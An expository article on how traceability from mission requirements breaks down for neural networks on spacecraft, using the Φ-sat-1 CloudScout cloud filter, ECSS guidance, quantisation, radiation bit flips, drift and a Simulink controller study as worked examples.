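# Loss of intended behaviour between system requirements and neural networks in spacecraft

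## From mission requirements to a trained network on board

Spacecraft engineers write down a mission's purpose as requirements and divide them until each is small enough for a team to build and test. They also keep a record linking every requirement to the code that meets it, so that a reviewer can check that the software does what the mission needs and contains nothing without a purpose. Since 2020, several satellites have carried neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than a programmer's instructions. A network can pass its tests even though no part of it corresponds to a requirement as a line of code does. Intended behaviour can therefore be lost between the requirement and the network, with no document showing where.

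### A cloud filter in conventional code

A small satellite with a camera usually takes more images than it can send to Earth. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) lists the limited capacity of the radio link to the ground among the biggest difficulties of such satellites. Operators can rent more ground stations, but the added expense undermines the low cost that made the satellite attractive. Many of the images show mostly cloud and are of little use. Discarding them on board has cut the number of images sent by up to about 67%.

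NASA's *SEH 4.0 System Design Processes*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes how engineers turn a problem into a specification. They first state a need, a single sentence that should describe the problem without including a solution. They expand the need into goals and then into measurable objectives, and from these they derive requirements, which are binding on the contractor. Once they have approved the requirements at one level, they use them as the starting point for the parts one level down, and so on.

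For a cloud filter, the breakdown might start with users needing usable images of the ground over a link that cannot carry everything the camera takes. A system-level requirement, which applies to the whole spacecraft, could set a number of usable images per day. From this, the engineers derive a requirement that the camera subsystem withhold any image that is at least 70% cloud. The software requirement below it limits how often the filter may be wrong.

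The 70% figure and the error limits come from a real filter. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes the cloud detector built for Φ-sat-1, a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite. Its accuracy had to be at least 85%. False positives, clear images that the filter classifies as cloudy, could not exceed 1.2%, because each one is a good image lost. The detector also had to fit into 5 MB so that operators could replace it over the slow link up to the satellite.

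CloudScout is a neural network, but a programmer could write a filter for the same job by hand. The program would classify each pixel as cloud or not by comparing its brightness in several colour bands with fixed thresholds. It would then reject the image if at least 70% of its pixels are cloud. A tester would check that the program keeps an image with 69% cloud and rejects one with 71%.

Traceability is the recorded link from each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it, and back again. NASA's traceability rule, *SWE-052*, requires projects in the agency's three most demanding software classes to link higher-level requirements to software requirements, software requirements to design components, and design components to code. Software requirements must also link to the tests that verify them, to system hazards and to any defects found. Teams can follow the links forwards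 to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find "orphan" elements, such as code that no requirement calls for, which they must then justify or remove. They can also use the links to find what a change affects. If the mission team decides to reject images at 60% cloud, for example, it can trace that requirement to one constant in the program and the two tests that depend on it.

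Verification checks that the finished product meets its requirements, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. The hand-written filter shows why engineers need both. If the specification says that bright white pixels are cloud, the program can implement this rule perfectly, pass every test and still discard clear images of Greenland, because snow is also bright and white. Complete traceability does not guarantee a good filter, but it lets an engineer who discovers the lost images trace the fault to the rule that caused it.

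### The same filter as a trained network

Some threshold methods detect clouds well, including some that cope with ice. Giuffrida and colleagues rejected these methods because applying several custom filters to every image takes too much processor time on a small satellite. A neural network suited the low-power chip they had.

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. It multiplies the pixel values of an image by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces a single number, in this case the probability that the image is cloudy. People choose the shape of the formula, and training sets the weights. Applying the finished formula to a new image is called inference, which for CloudScout took 325 milliseconds and drew 1.8 watts. The network occupies 2.1 MB and uses 16-bit numbers,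 so it has room for about a million weights.

Training needs examples with known answers, but the satellite's new camera had not yet taken any images. Giuffrida and colleagues therefore took 21,546 images from an older European mission, Sentinel-2, and converted them to resemble what the new camera would see. They added a noisy copy of each, for a total of 43,092. An existing cloud-detection algorithm, itself a product of machine learning, marked the cloudy pixels, and the team labelled an image "cloudy" if the share of marked pixels reached a threshold. In the first round of training, the threshold was 30% and the network learned what clouds look like. In the second, the team froze the layers that recognise shapes and retrained only the final layers, which make the decision, with the threshold at 70%.

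During training, a loss function scores how wrong each answer is, and an algorithm nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the average score. CloudScout used a standard loss with one alteration. For an image with label y (1 for cloudy, 0 for clear) to which the network assigns probability p of being cloudy, the loss is

−[ y · log(p) + 2 · (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

The alteration is the factor of 2, which doubles the loss for clear images. A cloudy image to which the network gives a 10% chance of cloud has a loss of 2.3, and a clear image to which it gives a 90% chance has a loss of 4.6, so training discourages discarding clear images more strongly than keeping cloudy ones. The 1.2% limit on false positives influenced training through this factor, which makes false positives less likely but does not enforce the limit. No calculation leads from 1.2% to a factor of 2. The team trained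 a candidate, measured it, and accepted it if the measurements met the limits.

The measured accuracy was 92%, which appears to meet the requirement. False positives were 1.03% of all images, but about 61% of the images were clear, so the filter discarded roughly 1.7% of the clear ones. That
 appears to be within the limit if the limit refers to all images, and is over it if the limit refers to clear images. The stated purpose was to avoid losing good images, which arguably favours the stricter reading. The printed formula for the team's summary score, F2, gives missed clouds four times the weight of false positives, although the team chose F2 to weigh false positives more heavily.

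The paper's abstract attributes the performance figures to the test set, but its results section says that they cover all 43,092 images, about three quarters of which had already been used for training or tuning. The paper rechecks every image because converting the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for the satellite's chip could have changed the network's behaviour on any of them. This is a sensible way to check the conversion, but the resulting figures are probably optimistic as an estimate of performance on images the network has not seen before. The procedure for splitting the data, as described, also did nothing to keep an image and its noisy copy on the same side of the split.

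The 85% accuracy requirement was meant to secure good predictions even in difficult situations, and the paper gives clouds over ice and over salt lakes as examples. In a much smaller test on 24 images of that kind, the network got 16 right, or 67%. It gave a partly frozen Aral Sea scene with 35% cloud a 99% probability of being cloudy, and gave a 1% probability to a salt-flat scene 87% covered by fog, which the training had not covered. So few images, chosen for their difficulty, cannot establish an error rate, but they do show that a network can meet an average accuracy requirement over a large set and still perform poorly in the situations the requirement was meant to cover.

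Setting the two versions of the filter side by side shows which links of the trace still work.

| Link that NASA requires | Hand-written filter | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirement to software requirement | Works as usual | Works as usual |
| Software requirement to system hazard | Works as usual | Works, though nobody can list the network's errors in advance |
| Software requirement to design component | The routine that computes the cloud fraction | The network as a whole |
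| Design component to code | Particular lines, including the constant 0.70 | General code that would run any network, plus a file of weights |
| Software requirement to test | Chosen cases, such as 69% and 71% cloud | Error rates over a sample of images |
| Software requirement to defect | A faulty line that someone can correct | A wrong answer with no faulty line behind it |

Traceability breaks down in the middle rows. The code that multiplies and adds is ordinary software, and a reviewer can trace it to a requirement to run networks correctly, but the code would be the same if the network detected ships. The file of weights makes this network a cloud filter. An individual weight traces to no particular requirement, or equally well to all of them, so a search for orphans finds either a million or none. Change analysis is also harder. Moving the threshold from 70% to 60% means relabelling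 the images and retraining, which may change any of the weights and puts every earlier test result in doubt.

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes the common standards for European space projects, makes the same distinction. It says that engineers can inspect, review and test older, rule-based artificial intelligence like any other code, because people wrote the rules. For the more complex learned models, it says that inspection of code "does not make sense".

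### Criticality and the European handbook

How much a broken trace matters depends on what happens when the software fails. European projects rank software in criticality categories from A, for the most severe consequences, to D. The ranking is based first on the software's function and the worst result of its failure, then on any compensating provision, which is independent hardware, independent software or an independent operator procedure that would contain the failure.

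| Severity of failure | Typical consequence | Category without compensating provision | Category with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of life, loss of the system, failure spreading to other systems | A | B |
| Critical | Loss of the mission, major damage to property | B | C |
| Major | Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | Minor degradation of the mission | D | No lower category exists |

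If discarding most of its good images would count as a major degradation, a cloud filter is category C. It drops to D if operators have a qualified procedure for switching it off and downloading images unfiltered. A network that steers the satellite is category B, because its failure could plausibly end the mission. A conventional controller on standby would lower the network to C, but the controller would itself be category B, because software that serves as a compensating provision takes the category that the function would have had without it. The backup then needs the strict engineering that the network would have needed. ECSS also recommends against using one machine learning component to compensate for another, since a common cause could make both fail.

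The handbook, dated 15 November 2024, is the main European guidance on networks in space software. It says that software that learns cannot currently rely on the standard verification and validation requirements in critical applications, because those requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, which follow fixed rules. The handbook covers categories B, C and D, but not A. It still applies to some networks involved in functions whose failure would be catastrophic, because such a network falls into category B if it has a qualified compensating provision. ECSS cautions that even category B software could have safety-critical effects, and asks for at least a systematic analysis of how the component could fail and the consequences.

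In its handbook, which is not binding, ECSS advises projects to apply the ordinary software standards as far as they can and to drop only the activities for which a network has nothing to examine, such as line-by-line review of its logic. It also acknowledges that the space agencies have no finished qualification standard for artificial intelligence, so each project sets its own. ECSS (2025) has since revised the general software standard, replacing the 2009 version on 30 April 2025. The companion handbook on applying that standard still dates from 2013, and work on updating it is on hold.

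### Payload networks and networks that control the spacecraft

Most networks in orbit have worked on the payload, the instruments that a satellite carries for its users. Φ-sat-1 launched on 3 September 2020, and the following month ESA (2020) announced that the first data showed images correctly sorted into cloudy and clear. On 22 March 2021, ESA ran cloud-detection networks from IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute, on its experimental satellite OPS-SAT. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) also describes the Japanese satellite KITSUNE, which has a network for detecting wildfires, and AlAinSat-1, whose network runs on a microcontroller. Researchers from Oxford University and the company Trillium Technologies trained a cloud detector in flight aboard a D-Orbit spacecraft, according to ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab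 at IGARSS*.

When a payload network errs, the mission loses data but not the satellite, and the loss can be hard to detect. If a filter discards a cloud-free image by mistake, nobody on the ground can find out, because the image is never sent down. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) argues that unreliable decisions by onboard filters in general damage the evidence that ground teams need to analyse the data and maintain the network. The Φ-sat-1 team avoided this problem at first by having the satellite save every image along with the network's decision, so that people could compare the two, as eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip* reported. This check is possible only while the satellite keeps the images that the filter is meant to discard.

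Networks that control a spacecraft are more recent. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory tested learned control on Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station, according to GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*. On 30 October 2025 a network from the University of Würzburg turned the small satellite InnoCube from one orientation to another, and it did so again in later tests, according to *For the first time, artificial intelligence controlled the orientation of a satellite*. *LeLaR* (2025), the project's own paper, presents this as the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller. The US Air Force Research Laboratory announced a similar flight in July 2026. These short demonstrations show that a network can point a satellite, but not how often it would fail over years of service.

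An error here can do more than lose data, because a satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact with the ground. In *On-Orbit Space AI*, a survey of the field, Wang (2026) therefore asks that learned functions affecting attitude or power respect hard limits and have conservative fallbacks. The Würzburg controller was also trained differently. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results, so reviewers have no labelled examples to examine. The ECSS handbook defines this method, but its guidance concentrates on learning from data sets.

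### Four approaches to the missing links

Engineers and researchers have proposed four ways to compensate for what the trace has lost, and a project can combine them. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence want to make the network's internal workings understandable to people, so that the network itself can be reviewed; Airbus Defence and Space includes such work in its certification programme. ECSS and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, on whose guidance the handbook draws, extend the trace to the data and the training process, so that requirements lead to documented examples instead of lines of code. Specialists in formal verification, some of whose methods ECSS cites, try to prove mathematically that a network's outputs stay within bounds for every input in a stated set. Advocates of the safety cage accept that the network may be wrong and surround it with conventional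 software or hardware that blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. ECSS describes this approach as more conservative than mathematical proof, and it resembles what American engineers call runtime assurance.

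## How a network's behaviour departs from its requirement

These four approaches have to prevent faults that enter at different times, some before anyone trains the network and some years after launch. A network may fail its requirement, in which case a good enough test would reject it. It may also meet every requirement and still not do what its users wanted, because nobody wrote that down. Retraining can fix a network that fails its requirement, but if the requirement itself is wrong, retraining produces another network with the same fault.

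| Mechanism, in order of appearance | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirement | The cloud filter discards wildfire smoke | Requirement |
| Labels and loss function | The filter copies the mistakes of the labelling software | Network, although the usual test passes it |
| Component score | The filter is accurate on average and loses many clear images | Requirement |
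| Training data unlike orbit | The filter errs on images from an unfamiliar camera | Network |
| Compression | Rounded weights change some of the answers | Network |
| Radiation | A particle changes a stored weight | Network |
| Data drift | The camera ages and its images darken | Network, if the requirement covers a worn camera |
| Behaviour drift | A thruster fails and the usual command no longer works | Network, if the requirement covers a failed thruster |

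### What the requirement leaves out

The cloud filter must withhold images that are at least 70% cloud, but its users want to see the piece of ground they asked about. A filter that meets this requirement will discard an image with 75% cloud even if a gap shows the whole of a flooded town, and will send one with 40% cloud even if the cloud hides the town completely.

Conventional software has the same weakness, but training makes it harder to notice. A programmer who writes a rule for detecting cloud will probably ask what to do about smoke, and somebody has to decide. If the training images contain no smoke, the question never comes up, yet the trained network still gives every smoky image a probability of being cloudy. It may discard pictures of a wildfire although nobody decided that it should. ECSS lists the difficulty of describing the intended function among the main challenges of machine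 learning, because projects often use machine learning for problems that are hard to specify.

Validation can expose this fault even though the filter passes the tests derived from the requirement. Users can look through a sample of images, including discarded ones, and mark those they would have wanted. Engineers can also run the filter on images of things the requirement does not mention, such as smoke, dust or sunlight glinting off the sea, and ask the users whether they accept the results.

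### Labels and loss in place of the requirement

The training algorithm uses labels and a loss function, but not the text of the requirement. Suppose the labelling software mistakes snow for cloud and marks 20 of 300 clear training images as cloudy. A network that reproduces the labels perfectly will discard those 20 images, but it will still score 100% in the test because the same software labelled the test images. To find the error, someone has to label a sample independently, preferably by eye and following written rules. ECSS recommends precise labelling rules and a standard procedure, especially where people do the labelling.

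Mission Persistence, a small satellite project of the Canadian company Mission Control, had to use imperfect labels for its neural network. *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which sorts image tiles into eleven classes such as water, urban land, snow and cloud. The team first tried to find the classes with clustering software, but it did not separate them well enough. They then took most labels from an existing land-cover map made with another satellite instrument, which they call approximate ground truth. The network's 86.9% accuracy therefore partly measures agreement with that map, and a correct answer counts as an error where the map is wrong.

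The loss function also carries a decision that belongs to the users, namely how many cloudy images they would accept to save one clear one. The Φ-sat-1 filter's loss counted clear images double. Let q be the true chance that an image is cloudy, given everything visible in it. The loss is lowest on average when the network's output is

p = q / (2 − q)

If the filter discards images with p above 0.5, it discards those with q above two thirds. This is the best policy if losing a clear image is exactly twice as bad as sending a cloudy one. With a factor of w instead of 2, the cut-off for q becomes w / (w + 1), so users who would accept ten cloudy images to avoid losing one clear one need a factor of 10 and a cut-off of 91%. A test can weight the two kinds of error by the users' own factor, but only if somebody has asked them for it.

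### A good score and a bad outcome

A hypothetical filter illustrates how much a single score can leave out. Of 1,000 images, 700 are cloudy, close to the 66% average global cloud cover given in *The Final Frontier* (Kothari, Liberis and Lane, 2020). The filter discards 90% of the cloudy images and wrongly discards 5% of the clear ones. Later, the share of clear images it discards rises to 30%.

| | Before | After |
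|---|---|---|
| Cloudy images discarded, of 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Clear images lost, of 300 | 15 | 90 |
| Images sent to the ground | 355 | 280 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 84% |
| F1 score for finding cloudy images | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| F1 score for finding clear images | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The filter now loses six times as many clear images, while its accuracy has fallen by 7.5 percentage points. It would miss the 85% accuracy requirement set for Φ-sat-1 by one percentage point, but would meet it if it lost 80 clear images instead of 90. If the filter also became perfect at recognising cloud, its accuracy would recover to 91% with all 90 clear images still lost. Someone monitoring the load on the link could even mistake the drop in images sent for an improvement.

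The F1 score combines the share of a class that the network finds with the share of its findings that are right. As a rule of thumb, ECSS advises discarding networks with an F1 score below 0.8. The worse filter passes if the engineers treat cloudy images as the class to be found, but fails if they choose clear images. ECSS warns that accuracy can be the wrong measure when one class is much larger than another, and recommends deriving acceptable performance from the mission's requirements. Here that means setting a separate limit on the share of clear images lost.

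*Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports in-orbit measurements from a satellite that had to point at the Moon. The satellite, a 6U CubeSat roughly the size of a large shoebox, carried a thermal camera and a network that marked which pixels belonged to the Moon. Ordinary software then found the centre of those pixels, a filter smoothed and predicted its movement, and the attitude control system turned the satellite until the Moon was in the middle of the picture. The team trained the network on board, using 40 images labelled by people on the ground. In the August 2025 session, which took about 13 minutes, the network's score for matching the Moon's outline rose above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

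The team retrained the network in December and used the new weights in all five tracking runs of January 2026. The average pointing error over the first three minutes varied greatly from run to run.

| Run | Camera images in buffer | Images per second | Control gain | Mean error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 4 | 1 | 2 | 199.7 |
| 9 January | 1 | 1 | 2 | 579.8 |
| 10 January | 1 | 2 | 1 | 176.8 |
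| 26 January | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 30 January | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 13.5 |

The control gain is the number by which the software multiplies the measured error before commanding a turn. The team had set it to 2 by mistake, so that a Moon 10 pixels off centre produced a turn of 20 pixels. The buffer added delay, because the network was working on images that were no longer current. A simplified calculation shows why the two faults are worse together. If each turn responds to the error one step earlier, the error x at each step follows

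x(next) = x(now) − gain · x(previous)

The swings grow by about 41% per step with a gain of 2, stay the same size with a gain of 1, and shrink by about 29% per step with a gain of 0.5. The January runs roughly fit this pattern, although the real system is more complicated.

The team changed several settings between runs, so the results don't show how much each change contributed, and the run right after the buffer correction was the worst. The early figures may also overstate the error, because the software sometimes placed the Moon outside the picture. But the network's weights stayed the same throughout January, so no score for the network alone could have distinguished the 580-pixel run from the 7-pixel one. The team could correct the mistaken gain without retraining because it was a number in conventional code.

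To find such a fault before launch, engineers need to test the whole loop with realistic delays. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) gives evidence that these tests can be accurate. It reports on another 6U CubeSat, whose network chose pointing directions that kept a sensor on its target and away from the Sun. Its behaviour in orbit closely matched a simulation, a test with the processor in the loop and a test with the hardware in the loop. The team ran the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, because nobody could have known these precisely in advance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the simulators are accurate than that they can predict a flight exactly.

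### Training images from another camera

A network should work on its own camera's images, but teams often have to train it on substitutes, as they did for Φ-sat-1. The network may respond to differences in colour, sharpness or noise that a person would hardly notice. Bonham-Carter and colleagues describe one form of the problem, covariate shift. With X for the images and Y for the correct labels, and subscripts for pre-launch and operations, the definition is

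P_pre(X) ≠ P_op(X), while P_pre(Y | X) = P_op(Y | X)

In words, the satellite encounters a different mix of images, but the right answer for any given image stays the same.

For Mission Persistence, the team trained the network on 189,159 Sentinel-2 tiles, adjusted to look like ordinary colour photographs. The publishers of the main data set had avoided cloud, so the team selected and labelled 9,714 cloudy tiles by hand. These make up about 5% of the total, whereas clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth.

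A network's accuracy can change with the proportion of cloudy tiles, even if the network itself stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is right on 60% of cloudy tiles and 88.3% of all others. On a test set with 5% cloudy tiles, its accuracy is 86.9%, well above the project's pass mark of 70%. In orbit, where two thirds of the tiles are cloudy, it scores 69% and fails. Bonham-Carter and colleagues report strong results in every class, so their network probably doesn't have this problem, but their overall accuracy figure alone could not have ruled it out.

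The most useful test before launch is to run the network on images from the same type of camera on another satellite. Mission Control included this in its test plan, and it comes closest of the planned checks to the conditions in orbit, but the paper gives no pass mark or result for it. Engineers can also break down test results by terrain. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) describes a cloud detector, CloudSatNet-1, which its developers evaluated separately on landscapes where clouds are easier or harder to distinguish from the ground. The final test is in orbit, where the network on the Australian satellite SpIRIT performed poorly before an update.

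### Compression for flight hardware

To fit a network onto a small chip, engineers often quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits, as the Φ-sat-1 team did. The quantised network should give the same answers as the original. But with 8 bits and weights between −1 and 1, the available values lie about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.003 becomes zero. Each rounding error is small, but the network adds up thousands of products in every layer, so an image that scored close to the decision threshold can be classified differently.

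*FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025), a review of networks on reconfigurable chips, finds that quantisation rarely reduces accuracy by more than 1%. It also cites a small radar-image classifier that lost over 50% at every bit width its developers tried. They had rounded the weights after training. Quantisation-aware training instead imitates the rounding during training, so that the network can adapt to it. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) lists a version of the Φ-sat-1 filter trained this way that reached 92.3% accuracy, about the same as the original. The survey also lists a cloud detector with 1-bit numbers that reached only 64% despite quantisation-aware training, but it worked on different and much smaller images, so the low precision may not be the only cause.

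Even a loss of 1% can matter. In the invented example, it means 10 more wrong answers in 1,000 images. If all 10 are clear images that the filter now discards, the number of lost images rises by two thirds, from 15 to 25.

ECSS advises teams to repeat the full evaluation on the compressed network, then test it again on the flight hardware. Running the original and compressed networks on the same images and counting their disagreements in each class is more informative than comparing their accuracy figures, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. ECSS also names software, such as TensorFuzz, that searches for inputs on which the original and quantised networks disagree.

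### Radiation damage to stored weights

After launch, the weights on board should remain the ones the engineers tested. But a high-energy particle can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, which is called a single event upset. Small satellites often use commercial chips because radiation-resistant ones are, according to Kothari and colleagues, about half as fast and many times as expensive.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In a signed 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4, while flipping the highest turns it into −123. In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, one flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768. Many flips will have no visible effect, and some will crash the computer, which alerts the operators. Wang also warns of silent data corruption, where the computer keeps running normally but produces wrong results.

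*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) provides measurements from hardware. The experimenters exposed a reconfigurable chip running a small network to a neutron beam, and compared the memory that holds the weights before and after. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) bases its estimate on a configuration in which the network did not learn, because learning alters the same memory and would have been indistinguishable from damage. The experimenters counted 492 flipped bits after 1.18 × 10¹¹ particles per square centimetre, which gives the memory a cross-section, its effective target area, of

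492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

Multiplying this area by the number of particles per square centimetre gives the expected number of flips. In the beam, a bit flipped about every 46 seconds, but the network used only 10,240 of the 262,144 bits, so a flip that could affect it came about every 20 minutes. These rates do not apply directly to a mission, because the beam is far more intense than the radiation in low orbit and consists of neutrons, while a satellite mostly meets protons and heavier particles. They still show that the share of memory in use matters as much as the chip's resistance to radiation.

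Lupu and colleagues checked every file on board the Moon-tracking satellite for corruption six and twelve months after launch and found none. They also saw no sign of radiation effects during their experiments, although they never tested the graphics processor's calculations for errors. These results are encouraging for commercial hardware, but the storage drive was on for only about 45 hours in that year. A filter that runs all the time would run for almost 200 times as long in a year.

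A checksum, a short number computed from the whole file of weights, reveals a change in the stored file, but not a bit flip in the processor or in a working copy. On the ground, engineers can flip bits deliberately and measure the effect on the network's answers, as ECSS suggests. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) compares such simulations with beam tests. A beam test shows more realistically how often faults occur, while a simulation shows how a fault spreads inside the chip, where instruments cannot measure it, so a careful project needs both. Ma (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, proposes repairing damage in flight by reconstructing corrupted weights from the intact ones, without keeping spare copies. Unlike a restored copy, the reconstructed weights may differ slightly from those that passed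 the tests.

### Data drift

Training data that differ from the inputs in orbit cause errors from the first day. Data drift occurs later, when the inputs move away from those used in training and testing. In the ECSS handbook's example, an image sensor wears out until its pictures are extremely dark or have less contrast than any in the training data, and software that should locate another spacecraft for docking fails to find it. A worn camera could also make the cloud filter misjudge clouds, even though the filter's weights are intact and its code is correct.

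Drift can also do harm when every image is of a kind that the engineers tested, because a difficult kind can become more common. Suppose the filter wrongly discards 2% of clear images over ordinary ground and 20% over snow. If 50 of the 300 clear images show snow, it loses 5 ordinary images and 10 snowy ones, which gives the 15 in the earlier example. If 150 show snow in winter, it loses 33. For this reason, ECSS recommends continuing to compare the inputs in service with those in the test set.

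A change in the inputs does not prove harm. *Orbit-AWARE* separates three states: a shift in the data; doubtful reliability, when the network's behaviour also becomes inconsistent; and confirmed degradation, which requires labels or other outside evidence. For a filter, that evidence must include images the filter marks for discarding. In the invented example, about 2% of these images are clear before the deterioration and 12.5% afterwards. A random sample of 40 would contain, on average, about one clear image before and five after, which is enough to justify suspicion.

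Sampling uses capacity on the link, and *Orbit-AWARE* gives an idea of how much. It describes a ground experiment that replayed 577 images taken after a wildfire in southern California. A network ranked the images for transmission, and the link could carry 58 of them. Of the 577, 130 were critical, meaning that they showed at least one badly damaged or destroyed building. The experimenters arranged the sequence so that the ranking grew steadily worse, until the network scored unimportant images higher than critical ones.

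| Method of choosing 58 images | Critical images delivered |
|---|---|
| Follow the network throughout | 32 |
| Always reserve a fixed share for independent samples | 28 |
| Increase independent sampling at the first signs of trouble | 40 |
| Choose with full knowledge of the labels | 54 |

Constant sampling yielded four fewer critical images than trusting a failing network, while sampling in response to warning signs yielded eight more. The experimenters built the deterioration into the sequence, so the replay illustrates the losses drift can cause but provides little evidence of how often drift happens.

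### Behaviour drift

In behaviour drift, the right response to an input changes, although the inputs can still look normal. In the notation used for covariate shift, P(Y | X) has changed. ECSS gives the example of an attitude controller designed for a full set of engines, which can no longer steer the vehicle properly after one fails.

Suppose a spacecraft points 5° away from its target, and the network has learned to correct this with a one-second burn of two thrusters on opposite sides, which turns the vehicle without pushing it sideways. If one thruster fails, the same command produces half the turning force and a sideways push. A 5° error is ordinary, so a monitor that compares inputs with the training data gives no warning at first. It may give one once the faulty response has put the spacecraft into an unusual position, but that may be too late to prevent damage.

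Before launch, engineers can simulate the failure of each thruster and see whether the network still brings the spacecraft back. In flight, they can compare the turn a command should have produced with the turn the sensors measure. Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to a failed thruster, but their thruster layout is usually stored in a table that an engineer can edit, whereas a network may need retraining.

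If the engineers required control after the loss of any one thruster, the network has failed its requirement, and the simulation could have shown this before launch. If they assumed that all the thrusters would work, the network still meets its requirement even though the spacecraft turns the wrong amount.

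## Whether engineers can review a trained network directly

An engineer who reads the hand-written cloud filter can spot the rule that treats every bright white pixel as cloud, and can ask before launch whether the filter will mistake snow for cloud. If engineers could read a trained network the same way, they could find many of the faults described above without waiting for a test to expose them. ECSS considers it pointless to inspect the code of complex learned models. Since November 2026, however, several research groups have reported that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read, repair and write the weights of small networks.

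### Why weights are hard to read

The aircraft software standard, DO-178, also requires two-way links between code and requirements. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that this process fails for a neural network.

Weights would be difficult to read even if there were few of them, because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, one unit might multiply brightness by 2 and replace any negative result with zero, and the next layer might multiply the result by 3. Using 6 and 1 instead of 2 and 3 would give the same output. The units in a layer can also be put in any order without changing the output, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. A requirement therefore cannot prescribe the value of a particular weight, and a reviewer cannot tell whether a weight of 0.37 is right without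 working out what the rest of the network does with it.

Training can also hide limits that would be visible in a conventional design. An attitude controller might contain a limiter that holds the satellite's turn rate below 2° per second, and a reviewer can trace the number 2 to a requirement. The designers of a learned controller might instead subtract points in the simulator whenever the satellite turns too fast. This penalty is part of the training program, not the software on the satellite. The network may learn to stay below 2° per second, but it may also exceed the limit whenever a fast turn earns more points than the penalty subtracts.

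Such a penalty does not guarantee that a network will stay within the limit. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, describes a 253-weight network trained by reinforcement learning to steer a tractor along a path. The network could earn at most 0.1 points per 0.05-second step. If it strayed more than 2 metres from the path, it lost 1 point, equal to half a second of perfect driving, plus whatever it would have earned on the rest of the path. It steered well on the simulated tractor used in training, but on one with slower steering it strayed more than 2 metres on 352 of 512 paths. No weight in the file stores the 2-metre limit, so a reviewer could not have found the limit there or noticed that the network no longer kept to it.

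### Limits in Simulink controllers

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, measured how often designs contain explicit limits. Engineers use Simulink to draw a controller as blocks connected by lines. Yusuf and Gaaloul collected 62 models from open-source repositories, the vendor's examples and competition benchmarks. Half were traditional controllers and half were "AI-enabled". The AI-enabled category includes both neural networks and fuzzy logic, which is a method based on graded rules.

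The researchers derived ten categories of block from 21 textbooks, papers and guidelines. They then extracted every block from the controller part of each model and recorded which categories appeared. The relevant category includes saturation blocks, which cap a signal at a maximum, and rate limiters, which stop it from changing too quickly. It also includes a few blocks with other purposes, such as friction.

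| Controller type | Models | Models with constraint blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PID (standard feedback control) | 11 | 8 |
| Model predictive control | 6 | 0 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | 4 | 1 |
| State-based control | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional logic | 7 | 0 |
| **All traditional** | **31** | **10 (32.3%)** |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 23 | 0 |
| Other deep neural networks | 3 | 2 |
| Fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 |
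| **All AI-enabled** | **31** | **4 (12.9%)** |

The literature showed a similar contrast, with constraint blocks making up six of the 31 block types in texts on traditional control and none of the 28 in texts on AI-enabled control. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that safety limits move from the visible design into training, which breaks traceability.

The totals make this shift look more general than it is. All 23 reinforcement learning models use the same standard template and are almost identical in structure, so they are closer to one design than to 23. Half of the other eight AI-enabled models contain constraint blocks, a larger share than among the traditional models. A model can also have limits without a constraint block. Model predictive controllers usually hold their limits in optimiser settings, which a reviewer can read, and the count excludes everything outside the controller, including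 limits in the motors. The study is good evidence that a common reinforcement learning template has no explicit limits in the controller, but weak evidence about other learned designs.

Yusuf and Gaaloul also surveyed 13 practitioners with experience of controller design, who looked at screenshots of 12 of the models, from an artificial pancreas to a rolling mill, and rated how prominent and how essential each group of blocks was. On a scale from 1 to 5, the practitioners rated constraint blocks as more essential in AI-enabled designs (3.1) than in traditional ones (2.5), although fewer of the AI-enabled designs have any. The one reinforcement learning model in the survey contains no constraint blocks, but the practitioners rated their prominence at 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2. Yusuf and Gaaloul think the practitioners mistook blocks that only reshape a signal for blocks that limit it. For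 another model, only 5 of the 13 recognised that the controller contained a neural network.

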